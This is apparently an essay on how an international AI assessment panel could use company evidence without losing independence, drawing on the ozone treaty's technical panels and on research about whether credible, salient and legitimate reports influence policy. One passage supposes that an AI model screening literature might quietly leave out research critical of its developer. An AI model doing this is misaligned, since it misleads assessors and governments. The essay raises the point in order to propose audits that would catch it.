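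Their scenarios combine high or low public trust in AI with more or less automation. In one, people trust AI summaries more than experts, and interest groups produce rival "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same papers. In another, the public turns against AI, and critics use detection software to discredit the IPCC for using it. Banning the tools would also deprive some authors in developing countries of help with translation and writing, which Buck and colleagues expect would benefit them greatly. But a search tool that covers only databases of peer-reviewed papers could miss official reports and indigenous knowledge. The scenarios are thought experiments, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge, and don't show how likely any of these problems is.

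An assessment of AI has an additional difficulty, because the companies that make the best tools are among its subjects. A model might leave out research that criticises its developer, and readers might suspect this even if it did not happen. The authors can test for it by reading a random sample of the papers the model rejected. If the model rejected 18,000 of 20,000 papers, and five of a sample of 500 (1%) were relevant, that suggests it missed about 180 relevant papers. The authors could then check whether the five had anything in common, such as their language or the company they discussed, and repeat the screening with a model from another developer.

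AI can also help with checking. It could have found the duplicate references in the UN panel's first report within minutes, and it could compare each claim with its cited source. This use is easier to defend than drafting, because a person can confirm every error the software flags. Any comprehensive IPCC policy on AI needs the consensus of member governments, which Buck and colleagues expect to be difficult. But the UN panel's leaders have been working out its procedures themselves, so they could introduce such checks before the 2027 report.

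## Can company knowledge be used without losing independence?

The companies that build AI hold much of the evidence an assessment needs. They know how they trained a model, which tests it failed before release and how customers have misused it, and they choose how much of this to publish. They also do many of the safety assessments of their own products, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary of the panel's first report. Assessors will miss important facts if they ignore company evidence, but by relying on it they may repeat what the companies would like governments to believe.

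Governments had a similar problem in the 1980s, when industry knew more than anyone else about how to do without CFCs. The ozone treaty's technical panel drew mostly on industry experts, and its advice helped speed up the phase-out. A committee that took a similar approach to the pesticide methyl bromide ended up in a long and bitter dispute. The two cases are useful evidence on when company experts help or hinder an assessment.

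### Three panels for one treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, ties assessments to decisions. Article 6, as UNEP's *TEAP Primer* quotes it, requires governments to review their controls in 1990 and "at least every four years thereafter", using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report.

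The treaty has three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers how ozone loss affects people and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers substitutes for the controlled chemicals and their costs. Because the panels are separate, an engineer who works for a refrigerator manufacturer can advise on replacing a coolant without helping to decide how badly it damages the ozone layer.

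TEAP has about 20 members, and five technical committees of roughly the same size do much of the detailed work. Governments nominate and appoint TEAP's members, and aim for half to come from developing countries. Members cannot also represent a government, and they take no instructions from governments or companies. The committees work by consensus but must report minority views. Governments do not approve the wording, and TEAP passes on each committee's report unchanged except for agreed corrections. TEAP also reports on technical progress every year, so governments do not have to wait four years to learn of a better substitute.

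### Why companies helped to phase out CFCs

In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), Edward Parson, who has written a history of the ozone treaty, explains why the technical panel succeeded. Two earlier studies had gone badly. In 1979 the Rand Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each examined how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. Both surveyed and interviewed people in industry, and the academy's committee included a few industry experts. Rand concluded that the country could cut its use by at most 25% at any price, and the academy put the limit at 50%. People who wanted deeper cuts did not know enough about the technology to show that industry was wrong.

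The organisers of the technology panel, who started in late 1988, asked narrower questions. They set up separate groups for uses such as refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. Each group judged whether a particular technology, or a change in how people worked, could reduce the use of a chemical in one application. Most of the experts came from companies that used the chemicals. The organisers at first excluded CFC producers, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction, but let these companies in after the first assessment.

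The groups often reported that users could make earlier and deeper cuts than people had believed, and these judgments usually proved right or slightly too cautious. Governments seldom disputed the groups' conclusions, and accused them of being too timid about as often as too bold. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* reports that later evaluations found the whole phase-out faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected. Some of the experts also taught other companies in their industries what they had learned, which made further cuts possible.

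Companies do not normally want to lend their best engineers to a regulator, since the result may be a stricter rule. But the 1987 treaty already required CFC cuts of 50%, and companies in the United States had by then stopped using CFCs in aerosols, where they were easiest to replace. A company that urgently needed a substitute could join a group that had more expertise than even the largest firms and protection from antitrust law. The company's experts also learned where new markets were opening and gained the respect of their peers.

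To solve these problems, the experts had to share technical knowledge with competitors as well as officials. TEAP's current rules protect such exchanges by excluding observers from meetings and restricting who may see drafts. This makes companies more willing to speak openly, but it somewhat reduces the group's legitimacy because outsiders can't watch how it reaches its conclusions. Parson found that companies still held information back when a judgement could bring a particular firm large gains or losses. When participants thought they could block further controls, they made little effort and the reports were weak.

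Confidential meetings of industry experts could easily have produced advice that suited industry. Parson thinks this rarely happened because the organisers chose people with overlapping expertise but different interests. A company selling a new solvent wanted a quick transition, while a company that would have to buy it did not want to pay for a rushed one. Each knew enough about the other's business to challenge exaggerated claims.

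Parson does not show how much of the success was due to the panel. Companies were already looking for substitutes because the treaty required cuts, and they might have found many of them without it. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) questions the broader belief that science drives policy and that governments need a single assessment to guide them. This criticism weakens Parson's account less than it weakens simpler versions of the ozone story, because he also thinks regulation came first. On his account, the panel helped companies make the cuts the treaty already required, and then showed governments that they could ask for more.

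### The methyl bromide dispute

Farmers use the fumigant methyl bromide to kill soil pests, mainly when growing strawberries and tomatoes. In *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, Gareau (2010) compares its slow phase-out with that of CFCs. He argues that the largest CFC producers accepted the Montreal Protocol only when they could see profitable alternatives coming. Methyl bromide producers had no alternatives to sell, yet they sat on the treaty's technical committee for methyl bromide from the start.

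Companies made the committee's work harder but did not control its conclusions. The committee had 65 members when it reported in 1994. Manufacturers and many users wanted the report to say that no alternatives to methyl bromide existed, members accused one another of bad faith, and the manufacturers attacked the report when it came out. Gareau calls the report vague, but it did say that users lacked a viable alternative for less than 10% of the methyl bromide they had used in 1991. In 1995 a majority of the members thought that producers could halve their output by 2001, while estimates among the minority ranged from a complete end to output to a cut of only a few percent. By 1998 the committee had found alternatives for 95% of uses.

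In 1997 governments agreed that industrialised countries would phase out methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical" uses. The test for a critical use was much looser than the test for continuing to use CFCs. Both required that no feasible alternative was available. But a use of CFCs also had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the other requirement was only that a government find that going without it would cause "significant market disruption". An exemption could therefore protect a fairly small group of growers from foreign competitors.

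From 2003 the committee had to judge requests for exemptions, often for a particular crop in one country. That year it reported that strawberry and tomato growers had workable alternatives for every use. The United States disagreed, citing studies of conditions at particular sites and an economic analysis that the California Strawberry Commission had helped fund. An American delegate warned that refusing the request could "shatter the fragile coalition" that supported international agreements at home. Governments eventually allowed American growers almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, and by 2009 the United States had more than 90% of the world's exemptions.

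The dispute led governments to review the committee. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists 39 members, of whom 27 came from developed countries and 11 had served for at least ten years. The categories of affiliation included research bodies, regulators, non-governmental organisations and fumigation businesses, but no longer manufacturers. Members declared their interests on forms that the co-chairs kept. Anyone who had helped prepare a request, or had a financial or professional interest in the outcome, had to stay out of the discussion. Experts from developed countries had to find their own funding to attend, usually from their employers.

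Governments then discussed how to make the committee's reasoning easier to check. A draft decision in UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) would have required the committee to state its standard assumptions, which governments would approve every year, and to cite evidence whenever it recommended reducing a request. Stating the assumptions would help everyone, but approving them would give countries seeking exemptions some control over how the experts judged their requests.

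When governments met in Prague in November 2004, American officials called the committee's conclusions "arbitrary", according to an environmental campaigner quoted by PANNA, a group that opposes pesticides. The other governments accepted the recommendations but agreed to consider larger exemptions at a special meeting the following summer.

The dispute is better explained by who stood to gain or lose than by the producers' membership. Nobody with much influence in the United States stood to gain from the substitutes, and the decisions created obvious winners and losers. Leaders of the ozone process had also expected CFC producers to obstruct the work, but said the producers did not do so after joining. The methyl bromide dispute also continued after the manufacturers had apparently left the committee. Conflict-of-interest rules that exclude experts with a stake can't stop a powerful government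 from rejecting the result.

### Does AI have what the ozone panels had?

Issues in Science and Technology's *Just Say No to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Targets* argues that the Montreal Protocol is a model only for problems that share its crucial features. AI shares some of them:

| | CFCs | Methyl bromide | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Companies could profit from them | Available for most uses, but its producers sold none | None for AI as a whole, though safer methods exist for some tasks |
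| Rules that create demand for advice | A treaty that required a 50% cut | A treaty with loose exemptions | No treaty, but some regional and state laws |
| Decisions tied to reports | At least every four years | Every year, on exemptions | None internationally |
| Rival interests among companies | Strong | Weak | Mixed |

The most basic difference is that AI has no substitute. Governments wanted to get rid of CFCs and keep refrigerators, but they don't want to get rid of AI, and many of its risks come from the same abilities that make it useful. An expert group can't recommend a different product that writes software equally well but can't write malicious software.

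Parson had a similar difficulty with climate change, where there were too many ways of cutting emissions for any panel to assess them all in useful detail. He proposed starting with small, well-defined problems that companies found hard to solve alone, and avoiding technologies that could decide which company won a market. For AI, a group might study how to protect a model from theft or how to record what agents do on a company's network. Each developer has some relevant experience, and an accident at one could lead to stricter rules for all. Ranking models by capability would be a bad place to start, because every participant would have a reason to hide its model's weaknesses.

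Laws already create some demand for advice. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that developers of the most advanced models are expected to assess serious risks under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, but that these laws leave the methods largely undefined. A developer that has to satisfy a regulator would benefit from an agreed method, much as CFC users benefited from help finding a substitute. Parson expected that an ozone-style panel on climate could work without the United States if enough companies faced rules elsewhere. The same could be true of AI, since American developers sell their models in Europe.

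However, the developers might agree on the cheapest method that regulators would accept. The ozone panel included sellers of substitutes who wanted faster progress, and an AI group would need members with a similar interest in higher standards. Companies that sell security or testing services could partly meet that need, although they might exaggerate the need for their own products. Banks and hospitals that use AI would be good at challenging both sides, because they pay for the safeguards and suffer when a system fails.

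Including these customers would also follow the ozone example more closely than inviting developers alone. Most members of the first technical panel worked for companies that used CFCs rather than made them. But a hospital knows only how a model behaves on its own wards, so assessors would still need the developer for evidence about training, or about dangerous behaviour it found and fixed before release.

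TEAP's link to government decisions is harder to reproduce. When TEAP reported that companies could do without a chemical, governments could tighten the treaty, whereas the UN panel's reports lead to a discussion among governments. A developer therefore gains little by sharing its evidence with the panel and risks little by refusing. Parson saw participation fail in a similar situation. A government or regulator could create an incentive by announcing in advance which decision would depend on a technical group's findings.

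### Company staff as members and reviewers

By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. He adds that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The United Nations describes all the members as independent of any company because they serve in a personal capacity. TEAP's members also serve in a personal capacity, but the ozone rules also require them, in detail, to disclose interests and withdraw from discussions.

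Industry had asked for a larger role. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wanted a balance of experts from universities, industry and government laboratories, and "equal participation" for states and other groups. Morse and colleagues wanted to exclude experts with direct ties to industry. Tech Policy Press's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* takes a middle position, arguing that many of the best AI experts have some connection to industry, through research grants or testing contracts, and that this is acceptable if enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial.

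The ozone record supports a balanced group, but the UN panel lacks the conditions that made balance work. TEAP put company experts into small groups with people who understood the same technology but had different interests. The UN panel's 40 members cover everything from biology to jobs, so only one or two may be able to challenge a colleague's account of how developers train a model. The UN panel also isn't split as the ozone panels are, so a developer's employee may help judge how dangerous the developer's products are, as well as how to make them safer.

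Company members can make the report more credible to other engineers and more relevant to current systems. They are less likely to bring confidential evidence, because serving in a personal capacity does not usually release people from their duties to an employer. The main drawback is a loss of legitimacy. An official whose country has no large AI company may wonder why four of the 40 places went to staff of American companies, even if all four behave impeccably.

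The International AI Safety Report limits companies' influence by using them as outside reviewers. A developer can point out that the writers have misunderstood a test, and the writers can ignore a comment that only protects the developer's reputation. This improves credibility with little loss of legitimacy, though publishing the comments would make it easier to see whether companies had softened the text. But reviewers respond to what is already in the draft, and a company that knows about a serious problem the writers have missed has no obligation to mention it.

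### Declaring an interest

The ozone rules show what a fuller conflict-of-interest policy could look like. UNEP requires TEAP and committee members to declare their interests every year and report any material change within 30 days. The declarations cover jobs, shares, patents, research grants and advice to governments, and include the interests of a member's partner and dependants. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. Members can withhold information to protect a commercial secret, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

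If a dispute over a TEAP member can't be settled informally, three-quarters of the other members can vote to exclude that person from part of the work. They can instead let the member join the discussion but not the decision. Even a member who has withdrawn completely may answer the group's questions. Assessors can therefore learn from a company's expert without giving the company a say in the conclusion.

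The declarations are now public, unlike in 2004. For example, Ian Porter, a co-chair of the methyl bromide committee, declares on UNEP's website that he is a research professor at La Trobe University in Australia and has led research on alternatives to the chemical. A grower who thinks the committee favours alternatives can take that into account, as can a campaigner who fears it favours methyl bromide.

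The EU's new scientific panel on AI also publishes its members' declarations. It advises on how to apply the AI Act to general-purpose models, and the European Commission announced the recruitment of the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The experts must keep company information confidential and may not take instructions from anyone. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports, as Tucker and colleagues note.

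Publishing declarations of interest, as Tucker and colleagues propose, would make the UN panel more credible and legitimate, but the rules on withdrawal would be harder to copy. The methyl bromide committee judged separate requests, so a member with an interest in Californian strawberries could sit out one discussion and join the next. A finding about general-purpose AI may affect every large developer, so a strict rule would keep a developer's employee out of most of the report, while a lenient one would have no effect. The milder TEAP remedy fits better. Company staff could answer questions about any chapter on advanced models, but the other members would decide its content.

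Ties to governments can also create conflicts of interest. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over a Russian nominee, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. TEAP's rules require members to declare significant advice they give to a government on the treaty.

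### Getting access to the evidence

With disclosure rules, readers can see who wrote a report, but the rules do not give the authors any company data. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the lack of access to models as one of the main obstacles to an international safety research project. Several of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew the companies' side of the problem.

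AI safety institutes have obtained some access to companies' models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the American institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let it test major new models before and after release. Officials can then see results before the public starts using a model. But the companies can withdraw, and an institute that depends on their goodwill may hesitate to publish embarrassing results. Withholding them would damage its credibility. The agreements also do not strengthen the institutes' weak legitimacy abroad.

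Laws can make access to company information less dependent on companies' goodwill. Since August 2026, Article 91 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from a developer if the scientific panel makes a justified request for information it needs for its work. Under Article 92, the Commission can also have independent experts evaluate a model and can request access to the model, including its source code. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

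Neither law supplies evidence directly to the UN panel or the safety report. The European experts must protect confidential business information, but they publish opinions that other assessors can cite. Legal powers should make the evidence more credible, because a developer can't simply leave out the worst results, and they also make it more relevant to the regulator that asked for it. But other countries may doubt that the evidence is fair to them when European officials requested it, interpreted it and withheld part of it, particularly if it is about their own companies.

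A trusted intermediary could collect evidence that companies would not give to a large international panel. National governments could be that intermediary. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes how they could gather and analyse data within a common framework, with the UN combining their reports and asking follow-up questions. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks in this way. This approach would cost the UN little and might give more countries a part in the process. However, the most important data would come from the few governments that host leading developers, and they could withhold anything that embarrassed a national champion.

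An independent organisation would be less exposed to that pressure. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure", in which different readers get different amounts of detail. For example, an evaluator could see the full record of a test in which a model helped with a cyberattack. The assessment's authors could see the method and the results, while the public would learn how often the model succeeded but not how to repeat the attack. More people could use the evidence, but they would have to trust the evaluator about the parts they could not see.

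An equivalent of the Health Effects Institute for AI could hold companies' test data and answer assessors' questions about it. It would have to work faster than the original, answering within weeks, or its evidence would describe models people had stopped using.

An important conclusion will sometimes depend on information a company wants to keep secret. TEAP suggested a way to handle this in 2004, when governments were sending it confidential details about growers. If TEAP couldn't write a report without revealing those details, it would tell the government concerned, which could either allow publication or have TEAP complete the report without them. AI assessors could offer developers the same choice and state in the report when a developer refused to allow publication. Readers would then at least know that the finding rested on incomplete evidence because the developer had chosen to keep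 some of it secret.

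## Do the three criteria predict whether an assessment is used?

Most advice on how to organise an AI assessment assumes that officials are more likely to use a report they find credible, salient and legitimate. If that is wrong, the UN panel could publish every member's interests and recruit from every region without gaining any influence. Few people have tested the assumption, perhaps because it seems obvious.

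### What the original studies found

The researchers who developed the criteria have made a strong and a weak version of the claim. *Information as Influence*, by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, says that the three judgements "determine" whether people change their thoughts, decisions and behaviour in response to an assessment. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, by Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), says more cautiously that reaching a threshold on all three appeared to be necessary for influence but not sufficient. Under this weaker version, governments may still ignore a report that does well on every criterion. It only rules out a report influencing people who find it unsound, irrelevant or unfair.

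The 2006 chapter opens a book of nine case studies from the Global Environmental Assessment project. The project began without specific hypotheses. Its members studied a first set of cases, noticed that scientific quality alone did not explain influence, and settled on the three criteria. They then went back to their cases to look more closely at how each assessment had gained or lost credibility, salience and legitimacy, and added some new cases. A theory will usually fit the cases it came from, so this second round was a weak test. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to explore propositions "rather than test hypotheses", and hoped later scholars would do the testing.

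They also counted slow and indirect effects as influence, including changes in how people describe a problem. This is realistic, but it makes influence easier to find, because almost any prominent report changes how somebody describes a problem.

The cases give the criteria mixed support. Liliana Andonova found that Polish and Bulgarian officials and other groups responded differently to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and traced the difference to how the assessors had worked, as the framework would predict. But Stacy VanDeveer attributed the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe mostly to political change in the region, because the assessments had changed less. Wendy Torrance reached a similar conclusion about the 1985 Villach assessment of climate change, which succeeded where earlier ones had failed.

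Noelle Eckley Selin studied assessments of air pollution that focused on Europe and North America yet significantly influenced worldwide negotiations over persistent organic pollutants, a group of long-lasting toxic chemicals. Their influence challenges the view that legitimacy requires wide participation. Other countries may have considered the assessments fair enough for their purposes, and they may also have used them because nothing better existed.

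### What policymakers say they want

Gemma Dunn and Matthew Laing asked policymakers directly what they look for in research. For *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, published in 2017, they carried out more than seventy semi-structured interviews with policymakers who had experience of urban water policy. The interviewees gave credibility and legitimacy much lower priority than the framework suggests. Dunn and Laing proposed four other criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility (ACTA). They concluded that the original three reflect how scientists see the relationship between science and policy, and do not capture what policymakers need.

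*Policy influence* (Laing and Walter, 2018), from a closely related project, helps explain the result. It drew mainly on interviews with 60 senior officials, utility managers and politicians in Australian urban water. Laing and Walter found no sign that the interviewees routinely ignored science. One interviewee said that officials "often get excited by what scientists tell us they have" but are then disappointed by what they get. Research answered the wrong question, arrived at the wrong time, or came with too many caveats to be usable. One senior official did not feel that policymaking lacked science. Governments and utilities could also turn to engineering consultancies, which increasingly supplied the evidence they wanted.

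The strongest form of this criticism is that AI assessors may be working on the wrong problem. An official who must write rules on AI in hospitals by March may not care which countries the UN panel's members come from. The official wants to know which tests to require, and will ask a consultancy or a developer if the panel can't tell them. Time spent making the panel more representative would then make its report less useful to its intended readers.

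However, Dunn and Laing measured what policymakers said mattered to them, which may differ from what affects their decisions. People often don't mention a condition that is already met. The officials whom Laing and Walter interviewed had very positive opinions of scientists, so they probably took credibility for granted. The results might be quite different among officials from rival governments who suspect that a report on AI serves someone else's interests.

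Peter Tangney replied to Dunn and Laing within months in *What use is CRELE?* (2017). He accepted that the framework is flawed and ambiguous, but thought that Dunn and Laing had fallen into some of the same ambiguities. He also argued that a framework should not be judged on interviews of this kind alone, and that replacing CRELE with ACTA would be dangerous. The original criteria at least point to appropriate priorities for using evidence in public decisions.

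ACTA could give high marks to poor evidence about AI. For example, a developer could give a ministry a clear and comprehensive guide to testing the developer's models just when the ministry needs it. The guide would do well on all four ACTA criteria even if the tests missed the worst risks. Tangney's reply is persuasive as a defence of credibility and legitimacy as standards that public evidence ought to meet. But this defence does not show that the criteria predict use, because a framework can describe how officials should choose evidence and still predict their choices poorly.

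### One word, several measurements

Part of the disagreement is about words. Cash and colleagues had already included timing in salience, so Dunn and Laing give relevance more weight by listing applicability and timing separately. They acknowledge that their list in effect counts relevance twice.

Heink and colleagues argued in 2015 that researchers use the three terms with conflicting meanings, which makes their studies hard to compare. For example, one researcher might call a report credible because outside experts reviewed it, while another might call it credible only if ministers believe it. They would then disagree about a well-reviewed report that ministers distrust. If both found that credibility mattered, their findings would be about different things. The same problem would affect a comparison of the two AI reports. The safety report had more outside review than the UN panel's first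 report, but this doesn't show that officials in Nairobi or Jakarta trust it more.

### Trust works differently from country to country

Even a consistent definition would not produce the same prediction for every country. Jean Miguel, Renzo Taddei and Marko Monteiro discuss what Sheila Jasanoff calls civic epistemologies, the established ways in which a society tests claims before it bases public decisions on them. Their discussion appears in *Influence*, a group of essays on the IPCC edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022). Jasanoff compared three rich democracies. In the United States, parties with a stake in the outcome produce much of the evidence and attack one another's claims in public, as they would in court. The British put more weight on whether an individual expert is trustworthy, and Germans look for a position that an inclusive group has worked out together.

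If Jasanoff is right, a respected chair with the final say over the text, as Bengio had under the safety report's first procedures, might reassure British readers more than German ones. American readers might want to see the report withstand hostile questioning. These are broad generalizations, and many Germans trust individual experts, but they are a reason to doubt that any one procedure will raise credibility everywhere.

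Miguel and colleagues add that who produced the science matters more in Brazil and India. During review, the Indian government challenged the IPCC's claim about melting Himalayan glaciers, but the claim stayed in the 2007 report. India later commissioned its own glaciologists and set up a national network that some called an "Indian IPCC". Scientists in Brazil thought foreign climate models represented tropical forests inadequately, and officials suspected that international assessments favoured rich countries' interests in the Amazon. Brazil also created its own panel on climate change.

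These cases fit the idea that each audience judges credibility and legitimacy for itself. They also show that a government may respond to a report it distrusts by producing a rival one. A country that doubted the UN panel's account of its AI industry could do the same.

Russia is harder to reconcile with the framework. Elena Rowe, whose work Miguel and colleagues summarise, found that Russian IPCC authors did not seem to influence the main decisions on climate policy. The government accepted the international consensus as part of a "political package deal" that served its economic interests and its ambitions as a power. It called on its experts to justify decisions it had made for other reasons. A government in this position can cite a report without considering whether the process that produced it was fair.

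### When agreement hides a choice

Some scholars go further and argue that an assessment can do well on the three criteria for bad reasons. Miller and Paul Erickson argue in their chapter *The Politics of Bridging Scales and Epistemologies* that presenting science as a unified whole too often helps exclude people from global decisions. If a report describes a problem as a matter of measurement, people who object to its assumptions may seem to be disputing the facts.

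Pearce and Mahony give an example in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. When the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, new models suggested that the sea could rise much faster than earlier assessments had projected. IPCC authors could not agree on how far to trust the new method, so they left the results out of their headline statements. A planner deciding where to build a coastal hospital might have preferred to know about the worse outcome, even with a warning that it was uncertain.

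The other example is the scenarios that keep warming below the agreed danger threshold. Many of them depended on machines and plantations to remove carbon dioxide from the air. These technologies barely existed, and some would have needed huge areas of land for energy crops. The IPCC gave little attention to whether people would accept this. In the De Pryck and Hulme collection, Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist make a similar criticism of the 2018 report on 1.5°C. The report called for sweeping changes to society, but its scenarios relied mostly on new technology and left the economic order much as it was.

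Suppose an AI assessment's scenarios for 2035 show rapid progress and few disasters because its authors assume that developers will have learned to monitor very capable systems reliably. Readers who approve of rapid progress would find the report reasonable. But the assumption would hide the choice between slowing down and relying on a monitoring method that nobody has yet perfected, even if no one intended it to.

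Cash and colleagues define legitimacy as what the audience perceives, so a report that hides a choice would keep its high score until somebody noticed the choice. This weakens the argument that such a report is not fully legitimate because legitimacy includes respect for differing values. As a remedy, Pearce and Mahony suggest reporting some disagreements instead of pursuing consensus on everything.

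### How the theory could be wrong

The framework's thresholds are undefined, but a more serious problem is that people can use it to reason circularly. For example, someone could infer that governments found the IPCC credible and legitimate because they relied on it when they negotiated the Paris Agreement, and then explain its influence by that credibility and legitimacy. If the only evidence that a report reached the threshold is that people used it, no report can count against the theory.

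The first step of that argument is also weaker than it looks. The scholar Shardul Agrawala argued in 1998 that neither the UN climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC. He even counted industry groups' attacks on its reports as indirect evidence of its influence. Lidskog and Sundqvist consider the popular version of this history far too simple. In that version, the first assessment led to the convention, the second to Kyoto, the third to a focus on adaptation, the fourth to the 2°C target and the fifth to Paris. De Pryck thinks people have asserted these links more often than they have shown them. Besides a report, each agreement followed years of diplomacy, elections and changes in energy prices.

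To break the circle, researchers have to measure the three judgements separately from the result, and preferably before it:

| What to measure | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Officials rate how fair the process is | Before they know the findings |
| Salience | Officials list the decisions they face and later rate how well the report addresses them | List before publication, rating soon after |
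| Credibility | Officials rate how sound they find the evidence | Soon after publication |
| Use | Coders who have not seen the ratings compare drafts of a decision and interview those who wrote them | After the decision |

The timing matters because people tend to find a process fair when they like its conclusions. A minister who already wants to regulate AI may praise an alarming report and then regulate, but both actions would come from the minister's earlier opinion. Researchers would therefore also need to record what each official wanted to do before the report appeared. Specialists could also check the report's accuracy, as a separate measure because officials may doubt a sound report.

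White, Wutich and colleagues show that people's opinions of a model can be recorded directly, without inferring them from whether anyone later used it. They had water managers examine WaterSim, a computer model of water supply and demand, and recorded what each manager thought of it. The managers were fairly critical of its validity, relevance and bias.

Suppose researchers did this for an AI report in 60 ministries, fixing a minimum score for each criterion in advance so that they could not adjust it later to fit the theory. In 40 ministries the report meets all three minimums, and 12 of them (30%) change a decision because of it. In the other 20 it misses at least one, and one ministry (5%) changes a decision. That one ministry would refute the claim that all three criteria are strictly necessary, unless the researchers had measured something badly. But the criteria would still be useful,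 because the report would have been six times as likely to change a decision where it met them. If the rates had been 30% and 28%, organisers could reasonably stop worrying about the criteria.

### The defence from one of its founders

In *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge and Action* (2020), David Cash, who helped develop the framework, and Patricio Belloy asked whether it still works when decisions link local and global problems, demands for fairness are growing, digital technology is changing quickly, and many people reject established facts. They concluded that "tentative explorations" suggest it does.

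In a peer review published alongside the article, one reviewer warned that the paper could be read as "an uncritical reconfirmation of an existing framework", since it set out to see whether the criteria were relevant and found that they were. The reviewer also thought it too easy to assume that people will accept science if the process is open and the explanation clear, because their values affect what they are willing to believe. But the reviewer said the criteria had been of "immense practical utility" to people who work between science and policy. Cash and Belloy acknowledged some of the criticisms and added to their discussion of legitimacy.

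Cash and Belloy's best answer to the charge of circularity is that they propose testable hypotheses. One is that explicit efforts to build lasting links between local and global institutions will make jointly produced knowledge more salient, credible and legitimate, and that more of it will then lead to action. This hypothesis has the right form because observers can see those efforts before anyone acts on the knowledge. When another reviewer asked how to test it, they added outlines for further research, including comparative case studies. The case studies would help if researchers chose the cases before knowing their outcomes.

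Even without such a test, the three criteria can be a useful checklist, and this is true even if they don't predict well whether an assessment is used. An organiser who asks whether delegates will find a report sound, useful and fair is likely to notice problems that an expert thinking only about the science would miss.

### What is known about the AI reports

There is little evidence on how the two AI reports have been used, and most of it concerns who has mentioned them. Mentions don't reliably show whether a report affected a decision. An official may cite a report in a strategy that was already finished, or drop a bad proposal after reading a report and never mention it. To show that a report changed a decision, a researcher has to establish what the government would otherwise have done.

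A citation may reveal little about an assessment's influence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report for the possibility that AI could lead to the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", the link between computing power and capabilities, and the weaknesses of current safety tests. It then proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could halt the development of dangerous models. The safety report made no such recommendation. Two of the paper's three authors work for the Existential Risk Observatory, so they probably took these dangers seriously before they read the report. The report gave them an authority to quote, which is a real effect, but no government has adopted their treaty.

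They also show how a finding can change as people repeat it. The proposal's summary attributes the warning about extinction to "leading experts". The introduction adds that experts disagree about how likely or how near such scenarios are, which was a large part of the safety report's content. An official who reads only the summary would miss that disagreement.

The safety report came too late to have influenced some AI rules, even if they resemble it. The EU's AI Act is dated 13 June 2024, only weeks after the interim report and seven months before the first full edition. President Biden's executive order was earlier still. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so its drafters could have used the 2025 edition, but showing that they did would require comparing drafts of the bill or interviewing the people who wrote it.

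References in national strategies and summit statements would be weaker evidence, because diplomats can welcome a report in a summit text without agreeing to act on it. Counting these references would still be an easy and useful start, if the count separated those that use the report to support a specific measure from those that only mention it in the preamble. Nobody appears to have published such a count for either report. There also seems to be no published survey of the officials meant to read them, and no independent evaluation of their effect on policy.

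No one has shown that the UN panel's findings changed any government's policy at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Governments had agreed to hold the planned talks on common understandings about AI governance before they saw the panel's report, so the talks were not a response to it. In Agrawala's terms, the panel may have influenced the process by keeping governments interested, but there is no evidence yet that it has influenced the outcome.

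The American refusal to back either report is only weak evidence that the criteria predict use. It fits the prediction that a government will reject work it considers illegitimate, but the administration has generally retreated from AI safety and might have rejected a report that met all three criteria. Clark and colleagues describe a long-standing view among scholars of international relations that scientific information has little independent effect on issues that involve a country's security or economic power, both of which AI affects.

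An AI report that nobody acts on would not refute the framework either, because officials often ignore advice. Laing and Walter cite a study of the US Congress in which even the largest and best-funded lobbying campaigns changed legislators' behaviour only about half the time. To test the framework, researchers would need to compare many decisions in many countries, including cases where officials read a report and did nothing.

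Researchers have a good opportunity in 2027 to test whether the three criteria predict use. The UN panel is due to present its next report in May, so researchers could ask officials at the start of the year how fair they consider the panel's process and what they already plan to do about AI. The General Assembly's vote in February 2026 is a rough measure of acceptance that predates the panel's findings. If delegations to the talks on common understandings kept their drafts, researchers could look for passages that changed after the report came out and ask the drafters why.
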